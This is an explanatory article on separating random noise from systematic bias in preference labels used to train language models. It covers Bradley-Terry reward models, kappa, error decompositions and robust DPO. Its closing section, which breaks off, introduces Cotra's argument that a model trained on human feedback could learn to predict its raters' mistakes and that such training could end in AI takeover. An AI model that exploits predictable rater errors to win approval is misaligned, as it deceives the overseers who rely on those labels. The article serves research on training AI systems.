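# Separating random noise from systematic bias in preference-label error

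## Preference labels and what makes one wrong

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater, either a person or a language model, judged to be better. AI developers collect thousands of these labels to train language models and to compare finished ones. They rely on them most for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as giving advice, explaining, summarizing and writing fiction. For those tasks, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), preference labels and written scoring rubrics are the two dominant sources of training signal.

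Some preference labels are wrong. A rater may click the wrong button by accident, which is random noise because it could happen on any pair. A rater may also consistently choose the longer response regardless of its content, which is a systematic bias, and anyone who knows about it can predict where those errors will fall. Collecting more labels tends to cancel out random errors but not a bias that raters share, so it matters which kind of error a dataset has. Telling them apart requires knowing how a label is produced and what it could be wrong about.

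### How raters produce labels

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example. A user asks, "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response is 356 words long and gives a numbered list of factors to consider, beginning with style. The other says in 53 words that it depends on the wearer's taste. The prompt and its two responses make up one pair, also called an item. A rater reads both responses and marks the better one.

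The necklace pair comes from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that four raters labelled each pair: two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two crowdworkers, people paid to do small labelling jobs. The raters could call a tie, and they marked whether their preference was clear or slight.

For InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at a time. Ranking nine responses could yield 36 pairwise labels from one person in one sitting. To save money, the team had only one contractor label most comparisons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, required three to five raters for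 each pair, who used a six-step scale and wrote a sentence or two of justification. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers.

An AI judge is a language model used in place of a human rater. The developer gives it the prompt and both responses and asks it to name the better one. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 labeled two 2023 datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, in this way. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the same idea to websites, giving the judge the user's request, the source code of two sites and a log of an interaction with each. Such judges are prone to position bias, a tendency to choose a response because of where it appears, so the paper runs every comparison twice, with the order of the sites swapped the second time.

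### From labels to scores to a language model

A label is a bare choice, and training needs numbers. Developers therefore train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater chooses response A over response B:

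P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model gives the long necklace answer 1.2 and the short one 0.2. The formula turns this difference of 1 into a 73% chance that a rater picks the long answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores leaves the probability the same.

For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picked the long answer, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31; if the rater picked the short one, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. The training algorithm then adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss. A less probable label moves the scores further than a more probable one, about 2.7 times as far in this example (0.73 / 0.27).

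Over many pairs, the fitted scores come to match the proportions in the data. If raters choose the long style on 70% of otherwise similar pairs, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This difference is the same whether the other 30% of labels are mistakes or come from people who prefer short answers, because the basic Bradley-Terry model has no separate parameter to distinguish the two cases.

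The scores then train the language model. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm known as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and had it maximise, in essence,

r(x, y) − β log( π_new(y | x) / π_start(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, and π the probability that the new or the starting model gives to that response. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without it, the language model can wander off towards odd text that happens to score well. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model to the pairs directly. Either way, no rater checks each response as the language model learns from it, and a regularity in the labels can reach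 the finished system whether or not anyone wanted it there.

### What a label could be wrong about

If two responses give different answers to a sum, we can use arithmetic to check which label is right, but we have no comparable way to check a label for the necklace question. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first experiments of this kind, reported that its comparisons lacked "unambiguous ground truth", especially where the two outputs were similar. To call a label wrong, we have to specify the judgement it should have recorded, which is called the target judgement. There are at least three candidates for it.

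One standard for judging a label is the rater's own settled preference, regardless of anyone else's opinion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for instance, participants choose the answer they would prefer to receive themselves. By this standard, a label is wrong if the rater misread a response, hit the wrong key or picked something they would not stand by on another day.

A settled preference may not exist. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a dataset in which people score single responses out of 100, for raters who had scored the identical exchange more than once. One rater scored the greeting "Hello" with the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to say which score was the mistake. The behavioural research they draw on suggests some tests of whether a preference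 is settled, such as whether it stays the same over time and when the wording changes. Even raters who pass these tests may interpret "helpful" differently, since it can mean informative to one person, comforting to another and actionable to a third.

A label can also be judged against the majority view of some population. Zhang and colleagues note that when a pair has several labels, it is standard to train on the majority vote. Every dissenting label then counts as an error, even if it is sincere. This approach requires naming the population, and the available raters may not represent it well. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

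A small panel can also disagree with the majority of the population it is drawn from. If 60% of people prefer the long necklace answer, most of a random panel of three will prefer the short one about 35% of the time, even if everyone judges carefully.

The last candidate is the label a careful expert would give, with time and clear criteria. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used the researchers' own judgements as this standard and checked hired raters against them. An expert target is most justified where a response can be plausible but false. For example, one prompt in HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset from Nvidia, asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group. One response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and does not find generators. A panel of raters who don't know the mathematics could well agree that this response was the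 better one.

Expertise helps less with the necklace example, and experts also disagree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues report that researchers in the summarisation project agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a rater who disagrees with one researcher may agree with another.

A label can be right by one of these targets and wrong by another. Suppose a rater picks the 53-word necklace answer because she finds lists tiresome, and she would pick it again next week. The label is right by her own settled preference. But if 70% of the product's users would prefer the list, it is wrong by the majority target. An expert's verdict would depend on the guidelines. An expert told to reward practical detail would probably disagree with her, while one told to penalise padding might agree.

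Written instructions often leave unclear whose judgment a label should match. The InstructGPT contractors had to infer what the writer of the prompt wanted, and that person was not the rater, a majority or an expert. An AI judge that assesses the qualities of a response more accurately still needs an order of priority among them, and *JudgeProfile* (2026) argues that developers should state those priorities explicitly. An error rate for preference labels therefore means little unless we know which target the labels were measured against.

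### Agreement, kappa and the error rate

Most datasets contain no independent record of the target judgement. What researchers can count is how often raters agree with each other. Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same label. It has a known weakness, which is that two people who ignore the responses and click at random will still agree on some pairs. Kappa is a correction for this:

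kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows the calculation for an invented set of preference labels and for a real set of checks from *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use what they remember about a user. In the real set, two annotators decided whether each of 400 requests was natural and answerable. Option 1 means "first response better" in the invented column and "acceptable" in the real one.

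| | Invented preference labels, 100 pairs | Checks by Lu and colleagues, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters chose option 1 | 37 | 391 |
| Only rater 1 chose option 1 | 13 | 6 |
| Only rater 2 chose option 1 | 14 | 3 |
| Both raters chose option 2 | 36 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 73% | 97.75% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 97.77% |
| Kappa | 0.46 | −0.010 |

In the invented column, rater 1 chose the first response on 50 pairs and rater 2 on 51. If both clicked at random at those rates, they would both choose the first response 25.5% of the time and both choose the second 24.5% of the time, so they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Their observed agreement is 0.73, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.46. Chance agreement in preference data is usually near 50% if the collector shuffles the order of the responses, because raters then choose each position about half the time.

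The real column shows why the correction is worth making. The annotators agreed on almost every request, but they also accepted almost every request, and accepting at random at the same rates would have produced slightly more agreement. The few cases that mattered were the nine requests that an annotator rejected, and no two annotators rejected the same one.

Kappa also depends on which labels are included. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, where the weighting penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. They calculated it after keeping only the three labels per pair that agreed best and dropping pairs where even those three were far apart. Zhang and colleagues found weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 on labels without that filter. The datasets and scales differ, so the filter may not explain the whole gap, but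 the 0.89 measures agreement among the filtered labels rather than among all the labels the raters originally gave.

Neither figure is an error rate. Take the invented labels again and suppose that each pair has one correct answer, the same for both raters. On the 27 pairs where they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. On the 73 where they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong, and the agreement itself gives no hint which. Averaged over the two raters,

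error rate = (disagreement rate) / 2 + (share of pairs on which both are wrong)

If the two raters are never wrong together, the error rate is 13.5%. If they are wrong together on 20 pairs, it is 33.5%, with the same agreement and the same kappa. Two raters who always choose the longer response would have a kappa of 1 and be wrong on every pair where the shorter response is better. Disagreement therefore gives only a minimum for the error rate. If the target is each rater's own preference, it doesn't give even that, since one person can like the long necklace answer and another the short one without either making a mistake.

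*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that single labels matched the researchers' judgement 72% of the time, and the majority of three labels matched it 77% of the time. The five-point gain looks like random error that voting cancels. The remaining 23 points could come from the researchers' own inconsistency, from summaries too close to call, or from a taste that the hired raters shared and the researchers did not, which extra votes would not remove. In every dataset, a measured rate of disagreement leaves open how much of the disagreement is random and how much could be predicted from the pair, the rater and the working conditions.

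## Random noise and systematic bias defined

Systematic errors can be predicted, unlike random ones. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, describes teams of five friends at a shooting arcade. One team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye. Most people would bet on a sixth shot landing in the same spot, because "the consistency of the bias supports a prediction". If the shots had scattered around the bull's-eye, the earlier misses would not help predict the next one.

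The same test works for preference labels. Suppose an analyst learns which labels in one batch were wrong. If this helps her pick out the wrong labels in the next batch, the errors were at least partly systematic. If it doesn't, they were random as far as she can tell.

### The error probability

Imagine that a rater from the usual pool gives pair x a fresh label. The error probability is the chance that this label contradicts the target judgement:

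e(x) = P(label ≠ target judgement | x)

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a paper on comparisons between recorded behaviours, calls the same quantity the "flip rate". The flip rate is the same for every pair under uniform noise and varies between pairs under non-uniform noise.

The chance of an error can also depend on who gives the label. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) therefore gives each rater a separate error process and treats a probability that depends on the item alone as the special case of a single rater. More generally, let z stand for everything the analyst knows about a label, such as the two responses, the rater, the time of day and the order on the screen. Let ē be the overall error rate. The standard split of a variance then gives

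ē(1 − ē) = Var[e(z)] + mean of e(z)(1 − e(z))

The left side measures how uncertain we are about whether a label is wrong if we know only the overall error rate. Var[e(z)] is the part of that uncertainty that the known features remove, and it measures systematic bias. The last term is the part that remains, and it measures random noise. The formula does not measure systematic bias when every label is wrong. For example, a rater who misreads the scale and reverses every label has an error rate of 1, so both sides are zero, but her errors are still systematic because the overall rate is enough to predict them all.

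### Three datasets with the same error rate

Three invented datasets each have 25% wrong labels. In the scattered dataset, every label has an independent 25% chance of being wrong. In the fixed dataset, raters always mislabel the same quarter of the pairs and always get the rest right. In the mixed dataset, raters always mislabel the same 10% of the pairs and have a one-in-six chance of mislabelling each of the others.

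| | Scattered | Mixed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two labels on the same pair agree | 62.5% | 75% | 100% |
| Majority of three is wrong | 15.6% | 16.7% | 25% |
| Majority of nine is wrong | 4.9% | 10.8% | 25% |

Two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, in the scattered dataset. For any pair, the chance of agreement is 1 − 2e(x)(1 − e(x)), so disagreement between independent labels on the same pair directly measures the random term in the formula above. It gives no information about the systematic term, since labels in the fixed dataset always agree even though just as many are wrong as in the other datasets.

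A majority of three is wrong when at least two of its labels are wrong, which happens on 15.6% of pairs in the scattered dataset. Adding votes would bring this rate as close to zero as needed, but in the mixed dataset no number of votes can bring it below 10%. Voting can also fail on pairs where errors are likely but not certain. If e(x) is 0.6, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73% of the time, so extra votes make the result worse.

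With only one label per pair, all three datasets have 25% wrong labels and no visible disagreement. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that noise is a statistical phenomenon that nobody can identify in a single judgement.

*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) found a similar contrast in an experiment on items in a network rather than preference pairs. The researchers corrupted the same labels ten times and counted how often each item was mislabeled. Uniform noise spread errors evenly across the items, while noise generated with a language model repeatedly mislabeled the same items.

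### Predictable from what?

The split between the two terms depends on z, so the same error can be random to one analyst and systematic to another. For example, the Bradley-Terry model turns a score difference of 1 into a 73% chance of choosing the long necklace answer. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the model from raters who never behave randomly. Each rater adds a personal bias to the true score of each response and always picks the higher total. If the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve, 73% of raters choose the long answer. They note that the same formula follows if the scores are fixed and each choice is partly random.

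A second label from the same rater on the same pair could show whether each rater's choice is fixed or varies, which can't be determined from one anonymous label per pair. If each rater's choice is fixed, retest agreement is 100%. If every rater picks the long answer with a probability of 73% each time, retest agreement is 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%.

AI judges offer a more extreme case. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) ran several judges in a mode that always selects the most probable next word, so that any change in a verdict came from a change in the text. Small changes to punctuation or tone still reversed some verdicts. Informal wording, for example, reversed about 12% of a Llama model's verdicts. These reversals would look random to someone who knew only the topic and quality of the responses, but running the judge again on the same text would reproduce them. The size of the effect depends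 heavily on the judge. For the GPT model in the study, each type of change on its own reversed only about 2% of verdicts.

Psychologists who study human judgement have long drawn the line between systematic and random in this relative way. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a method that fits a formula to one person's judgements, using recorded facts about each case. The method treats whatever the formula predicts as systematic and the remainder as error. In a 1976 study by Roose and Doherty, 16 insurance managers judged job candidates described by 66 facts each. The fitted formulas correlated with the managers' judgements at between 0.45 and 0.70, so they accounted for roughly 20% to 49% of the variance. The remainder may have come partly from inconsistency and partly from facts, or combinations of facts, that the formulas left out.

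An error is predictable only if the prediction works on new labels, because a flexible enough model can "predict" any set of past errors by memorising them. Roose and Doherty checked their formulas on 160 cases that they had kept out of the fitting.

Knowing only part of what causes label errors may be enough to detect them. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reversed labels in two preference datasets according to a rule based on response length, how predictable the text was to a language model, and the gap between the two responses' scores. They then trained a second model to find the reversed labels from length alone, and it gave clearly higher flip probabilities to those labels than to the others. Because their rule included length, the result doesn't show how well length would predict real raters' errors.

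### Bias, level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise

The best-known decomposition of judgement error comes from the book *Noise*. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, summarise its first two equations, and Doherty and colleagues give the third:

mean squared error = bias² + system noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

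Bias is the average error, and system noise is the variability of the errors. Wahid and colleagues illustrate the parts of system noise with cancer doctors who outline tumours on scans. Level noise arises when one doctor consistently draws larger outlines than another. Pattern noise arises when doctors differ in how they outline particular kinds of tumour. Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing circumstances such as fatigue or time pressure.

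Each part has a rough counterpart in preference labels.

| Part | Example | What could predict the error |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | All raters favour longer responses | The responses |
| Level noise | One rater picks the first position 60% of the time, another 45% | The rater and the order |
| Stable pattern noise | One rater favours short answers and the others don't | The rater and the responses together |
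| Occasion noise | A rater labels the same pair differently on two days | The conditions, if anyone recorded them |

The word "noise" is broader here than random noise as defined above. Level noise and stable pattern noise are predictable once we know the rater, so they are systematic by the test of predictability. Only occasion noise might be random error. Wahid and colleagues point out that the same psychological bias can contribute to either term in the first equation, because it adds to bias if most people share it and to noise if it differs between people. Doherty and colleagues object to calling stable differences noise, since they may reflect honest differences of opinion.

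A tumour outline can be too large or too small, but a preference label such as "response A is better" can't be too high or too low. To calculate an average error for preference labels, we have to choose a direction, such as towards the first response or towards the longer one, and the result depends on that choice. For example, if the order of the responses is shuffled, a rater who always picks the shorter response will pick the first one about half the time. A perfectly accurate rater will too, so their average errors measured by position are the same.

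Level noise is easier to interpret when labels have a natural direction, such as safe or unsafe. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed AI judges on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and found that differences between judge models were the largest source of variance. Scores for single items varied a lot between repeated runs, but this variation contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score because averaging over many items almost cancelled it.

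The squared-error equation also behaves oddly when a label has only two values. Code a correct label as 0 and a wrong one as 1. For one pair, the average error is e(x) and the variance is e(x)(1 − e(x)), so the equation becomes

e(x) = e(x)² + e(x)(1 − e(x))

In the scattered dataset this gives 0.25 = 0.0625 + 0.1875. The first term, a quarter of the squared error, counts as bias even though the individual mistakes are unpredictable. Random errors on a continuous scale can cancel when they go in opposite directions, but a two-valued label can be wrong in only one direction, so random mistakes always pull its average away from the correct answer.

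Pattern noise is also hard to measure on such labels. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had people judge, for example, whether everyday sentences were plausible. They first measured pattern noise as the spread of the sentences' average labels. But if everyone agrees that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not, this measure comes to 0.49, even though no one disagrees. They therefore proposed a second measure, which takes the spread of labels within each sentence and calculates how much that spread varies between sentences. It is zero when everyone agrees, but as they define it, it is also zero when raters split evenly on every sentence, because every sentence then has the same spread. With enough raters, the scattered dataset would score close to zero.

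### Noise that depends on the class and noise that depends on the pair

Research on label noise developed around classification, where a label assigns an item to a class such as "wolf" or "husky". The simplest assumption is that every label has the same chance of being wrong. A common refinement is class-dependent noise, in which that chance depends only on the item's true class. Raters might mislabel huskies as wolves more often than wolves as huskies, but every husky has the same chance of being mislabeled. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, reported that most existing algorithms assumed noise independent of the item's features.

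A preference label has only two classes, "first response better" and "second response better". Let ε₁ be the chance of an error when the first response is really better and ε₂ the chance when the second is. If the collector shuffles the order, each response is equally likely to come first, and

error rate = (ε₁ + ε₂) / 2

share of labels choosing the first response = 1/2 + (ε₂ − ε₁) / 2

Suppose the first and second responses are each better in half of the pairs, and raters make errors on 15% of pairs when the first is better and 35% when the second is. The overall error rate is 25%, and raters choose the first response 60% of the time, a position bias of 10 percentage points. Class-dependent noise therefore amounts to one error rate plus a position bias, and it can't represent a preference for longer, more confident or more flattering responses.

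*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for recorded data. Swapping the two responses and reversing the label doesn't change a record's meaning. Doing this to a random half of the records merges the two class error rates into a single average. In the paper's example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs. Raters make no errors on those pairs and mislabel half of the rest, so the merged rate is 10%.

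They also give the example of a rater who always prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's. This is class-dependent noise only if GPT-4's response always appears in the same position. If the order is shuffled, she errs on exactly the pairs where GPT-3.5 wrote the better response. If these make up 20% of the data, she has an error rate of 20% and no position bias, but e(x) is 1 on those pairs and 0 on the others, so the 20% average is not the error rate on any pair. The proof doesn't cover her even when the order is fixed, because it requires both class error rates to be below 50%.

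Errors like hers are item-dependent, meaning that the chance of an error varies with the pair. Chen, Ye and colleagues used a hypothesis test in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (2020) to argue that the noise in a real-world classification dataset was unlikely to depend only on class. Xu and colleagues consider it equally unfounded to assume that errors in preference labels don't depend on the content.

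Even item-dependent models often exclude the most error-prone pairs. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two class error rates to add up to less than 1 for every item. With shuffled preference pairs, this means e(x) must be below 0.5 for every pair. The fixed dataset breaks this condition on a quarter of its pairs, although 75% of its labels are right overall. Xu and colleagues' model permits values above 0.5, but its features include only the difference in length between the two responses, not which one is longer. It can therefore learn that raters make more mistakes on long pairs, but not that they tend to choose the longer response.

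### Near-ties, hard pairs, tired raters and brevity

Pairs of responses with nearly equal quality are an obvious source of noise. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, assume that the chance of a correct label rises from 50% towards 100% as the gap in quality grows. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) simulates the same idea by setting the probability of flipping a label to the lower of the two reward scores divided by their sum. Scores of 0.4 and 0.6 give a flip probability of 40%, and scores of 0.1 and 0.9 give 10%, before the researchers rescale the rates.

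We can predict that labels on near-ties will be wrong more often than usual, but not which ones. If e(x) is 0.45, almost all the uncertainty about a given label is random, so adding votes reduces error slowly, and a majority vote of nine labels is still wrong 38% of the time. If the target judgement is a tie, there is no wrong label to predict.

Errors on close pairs can be systematic as well as random. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates an AI rater whose scores are the true scores with a fixed tilt in one direction. A small tilt can reverse a small difference in quality but not a large one, so this rater's errors also occur mostly on close pairs, and it would repeat them all if asked again. Only repeated labels, or a feature that reveals the tilt, would distinguish this rater from one who guesses.

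Errors on clear cases are more informative than errors on cases that split the human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) argues that if a judge's apparent errors came from noise in the human labels, they should fall both above and below the label and be concentrated where the raters disagreed. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, 99.5% of the errors made by a judge named Jev Choice were scores below the human score. On the factuality of long answers, the same judge matched the human score on 46.3% of the 95 items where the raters disagreed, but on only 17.4% of the 23 where they were unanimous. These are graded scores rather than pairwise choices, and 23 items is a small sample, but the ELLIPSE result in particular is hard to attribute to chance.

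*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that a careless click or a swapped pair can spoil an easy comparison, so an error on a clear case does not always have a deeper cause. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) gives its simulated rater separate settings for two error mechanisms. One makes choices less certain as the difference between the two options narrows, and the other reverses any label with a fixed probability, regardless of that difference.

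A pair can also be difficult without being close, as in the earlier example of the Sieve of Eratosthenes offered for the wrong problem. Raters who know they don't understand the question may guess, which puts e(x) near 0.5. If they recognise the famous name and trust it, e(x) could be near 1. Difficulty predicts errors, but it doesn't determine whether more votes from the same pool would correct them.

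A tired rater produces what the book calls occasion noise. Suppose she labels equal numbers of pairs in the morning and evening, and mislabels 10% in the morning and 40% in the evening, for an overall error rate of 25%. If the dataset has no timestamps, all the variation looks random to the analyst. With timestamps, Var[e(z)] is 0.0225 out of a total variance of 0.1875, so the time of day accounts for 12% of the uncertainty about which labels are wrong. The other 88% remains random unless tiredness changes how she chooses, for instance by making her click the first response without reading the second.

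Removing a few unreliable raters may not solve the problem of label error. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how inconsistently each rater behaved in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about harm. Most raters were more consistent than a random baseline, but the scores varied continuously, with no separate cluster of unreliable raters.

In a final example, one rater in a pool of four always chooses the shorter response, and the other three are always right. When the longer response is better, a label from a randomly chosen rater has a 25% chance of being wrong. Without rater names, labels drawn this way look like the scattered dataset, but with names and word counts, every error is predictable. Her bias is systematic but not shared, so her colleagues will outvote her when all four label the same pair. Her choices count as errors only if the labels are meant to capture something other than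 her own settled preference.

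## What training does with each kind of error

The scattered and fixed datasets have the same error rate, but a language model would learn different things from them. Scattered errors mostly blur the difference between better and worse responses. In the fixed dataset, raters always mislabel certain pairs, and if those pairs have something in common, a model can learn the mistakes along with the task.

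### Random flips compress the scores

Suppose raters would choose response A over response B with probability p, and an accident then reverses each label with the same probability ε. The data will show A as the winner if raters chose A and nothing reversed the label, or if they chose B and something did:

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

At a flip rate of 25%, the 73% chance of choosing the long necklace answer drops to 62%, and a 95% chance drops to 73%. As long as the flip rate ε is below 50%, a 50% chance stays the same and every other probability moves towards 50% without crossing it, so the response that raters prefer still gets most of the labels.

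A reward model fitted to labels with random flips gives smaller score differences, and training needs more data. For a simplified class of models, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, estimate that the number of labels required grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the probability that a label is flipped, provided the developer corrects for the flips.

| Flip rate | Fitted difference if the true one is 1 | Fitted difference if the true one is 3 | Labels required, relative to clean data |
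|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.83 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.98 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.37 | 25 |

Label flips shrink large score differences by a larger factor than small ones, so the shrunken differences are inconsistent with each other. If A outscores B by 3 and B outscores C by 3, then A outscores C by 6. At a flip rate of 25%, the differences that match the labels are 0.98 between A and B, 0.98 between B and C, and 1.09 between A and C. No three scores can have those differences, because the first two add up to 1.96, so the reward model can only approximate them. If the dataset compares each pair equally often, the fitted scores still rank A above B and B above C.

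We can't determine ε from the labels on one pair, because a flipped label looks the same as a real preference for the other response. Pairs with an obvious winner are more informative, because even the better response can't be expected to win more than 1 − ε of the labels. If gibberish wins 10% of the time against a sensible answer, ε is probably near 10%, provided raters are as careless on such pairs as on the rest.

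### A loss that corrects for a known flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues changed the training loss so that the flips cancel on average. They worked with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a response's score depends on how much more probable the new language model makes it than the starting model did. The same correction applies to a separate reward model. Write L(label) for the usual loss on a label and L(reversed) for the loss if the label had gone the other way. Their method, robust DPO, minimises

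[(1 − ε) L(label) − ε L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

In the necklace example, the loss was 0.31 for a label that favoured the long answer and 1.31 for one that favoured the short answer. If the correct label favours the long answer and ε is 25%, the corrected loss is −0.19 when the label is intact and 1.81 when it is flipped. The average corrected loss is 0.75 × (−0.19) + 0.25 × 1.81, or 0.31, which is the loss on the correct label.

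Conservative DPO, an older method, adds the two losses, whereas robust DPO subtracts one from the other. It minimises (1 − ε) L(label) + ε L(reversed), which has the same effect on the fitted scores as flipping the labels a second time. Conservative DPO can stop a model from becoming overconfident, but it compresses the scores further.

The proof for robust DPO assumes that the developer knows ε and that ε is the same for every pair. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. Their main experiment met both conditions. A language model wrote pairs of continuations for the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the correct label for each pair. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear gap in sentiment and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps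 on 10,000 pairs, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, conservative DPO reached 0.83, and robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports a smaller benefit on chat data. The researchers flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of about 20,000 labels at random and gave both corrections the true flip rate. They then used a reward model to compare each trained model with one trained on clean labels using ordinary DPO. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good.

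| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Conservative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 43.9% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 36.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 29.9% |

Robust DPO recovered part of the lost performance at every flip rate. Correcting for a known flip rate ε removes the distortion in the average loss, but it doesn't restore the information that the flips destroyed. A dataset with 30% of its labels flipped is worth about a sixth as many clean labels, according to the factor in the first table.

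### The cost of noise in trained models

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how the harm from noise grows with the noise rate. They trained a small language model with DPO on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering in dialogues. The correct labels came from a larger reward model, and they corrupted these labels at rates from 5% to 50%. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's responses beat the starting model's.

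Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² also rises slowly at first and then steeply as ε approaches one half. Training still helped at a noise rate of 45%, where the win rate stayed above 50%, but training on completely random labels made the model worse than before.

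Gao and colleagues compared three types of random noise, found no significant difference between them, and concluded that the noise rate matters more than the type. One type flipped labels uniformly, another made the choice less certain when the two scores were close, and the third added random errors to the scores of both responses. None of them favoured a recognisable kind of response, such as a longer one, so the conclusion applies only to random noise and not to systematic bias.

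The often-repeated range of 20% to 40% noise in real datasets comes from a table that combines disagreement rates for human raters, AI judges and reward models on different tasks. Some of that disagreement may come from differences of taste or from errors in the reference labels, so a developer can't use a figure from this table to read the expected loss off the win-rate curve.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested errors in both the strength and the direction of preferences. They used HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (it is much better). Their reward model learns score thresholds between these levels from the data. They replaced a share of the labels with random ones in one condition, and moved labels one level up or down with equal probability in the other. They used RewardBench, a standard test of reward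 models, to measure how often each model ranked pairs correctly.

| Share of labels changed | Random replacement | One-level shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

The random condition is milder than its percentages suggest. A random label on the seven-point scale reverses the preference only three times in seven, so replacing half of the labels reverses about 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties. Accuracy still fell by almost nine points, whereas the shifts did little harm even when they affected every label.

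Afsharrad and colleagues call the second condition "systematic shift noise" and say that it represents raters who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. But the direction of each shift was random, so the errors weren't systematic in the sense of being predictable. A one-level shift can at most turn "slightly better" into a tie, so it also can't reverse a preference. The experiment is good evidence that a reward model can tolerate small errors in preference strength, but it didn't test a bias that makes raters choose the worse response.

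### A model that predicts its raters

Random errors give a model nothing to aim for. Predictable errors do, and this difference matters to an argument that Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures*, made in 2022. Her essay argues that a common way of training AI could end in an AI takeover. The step that concerns label errors has four premises:

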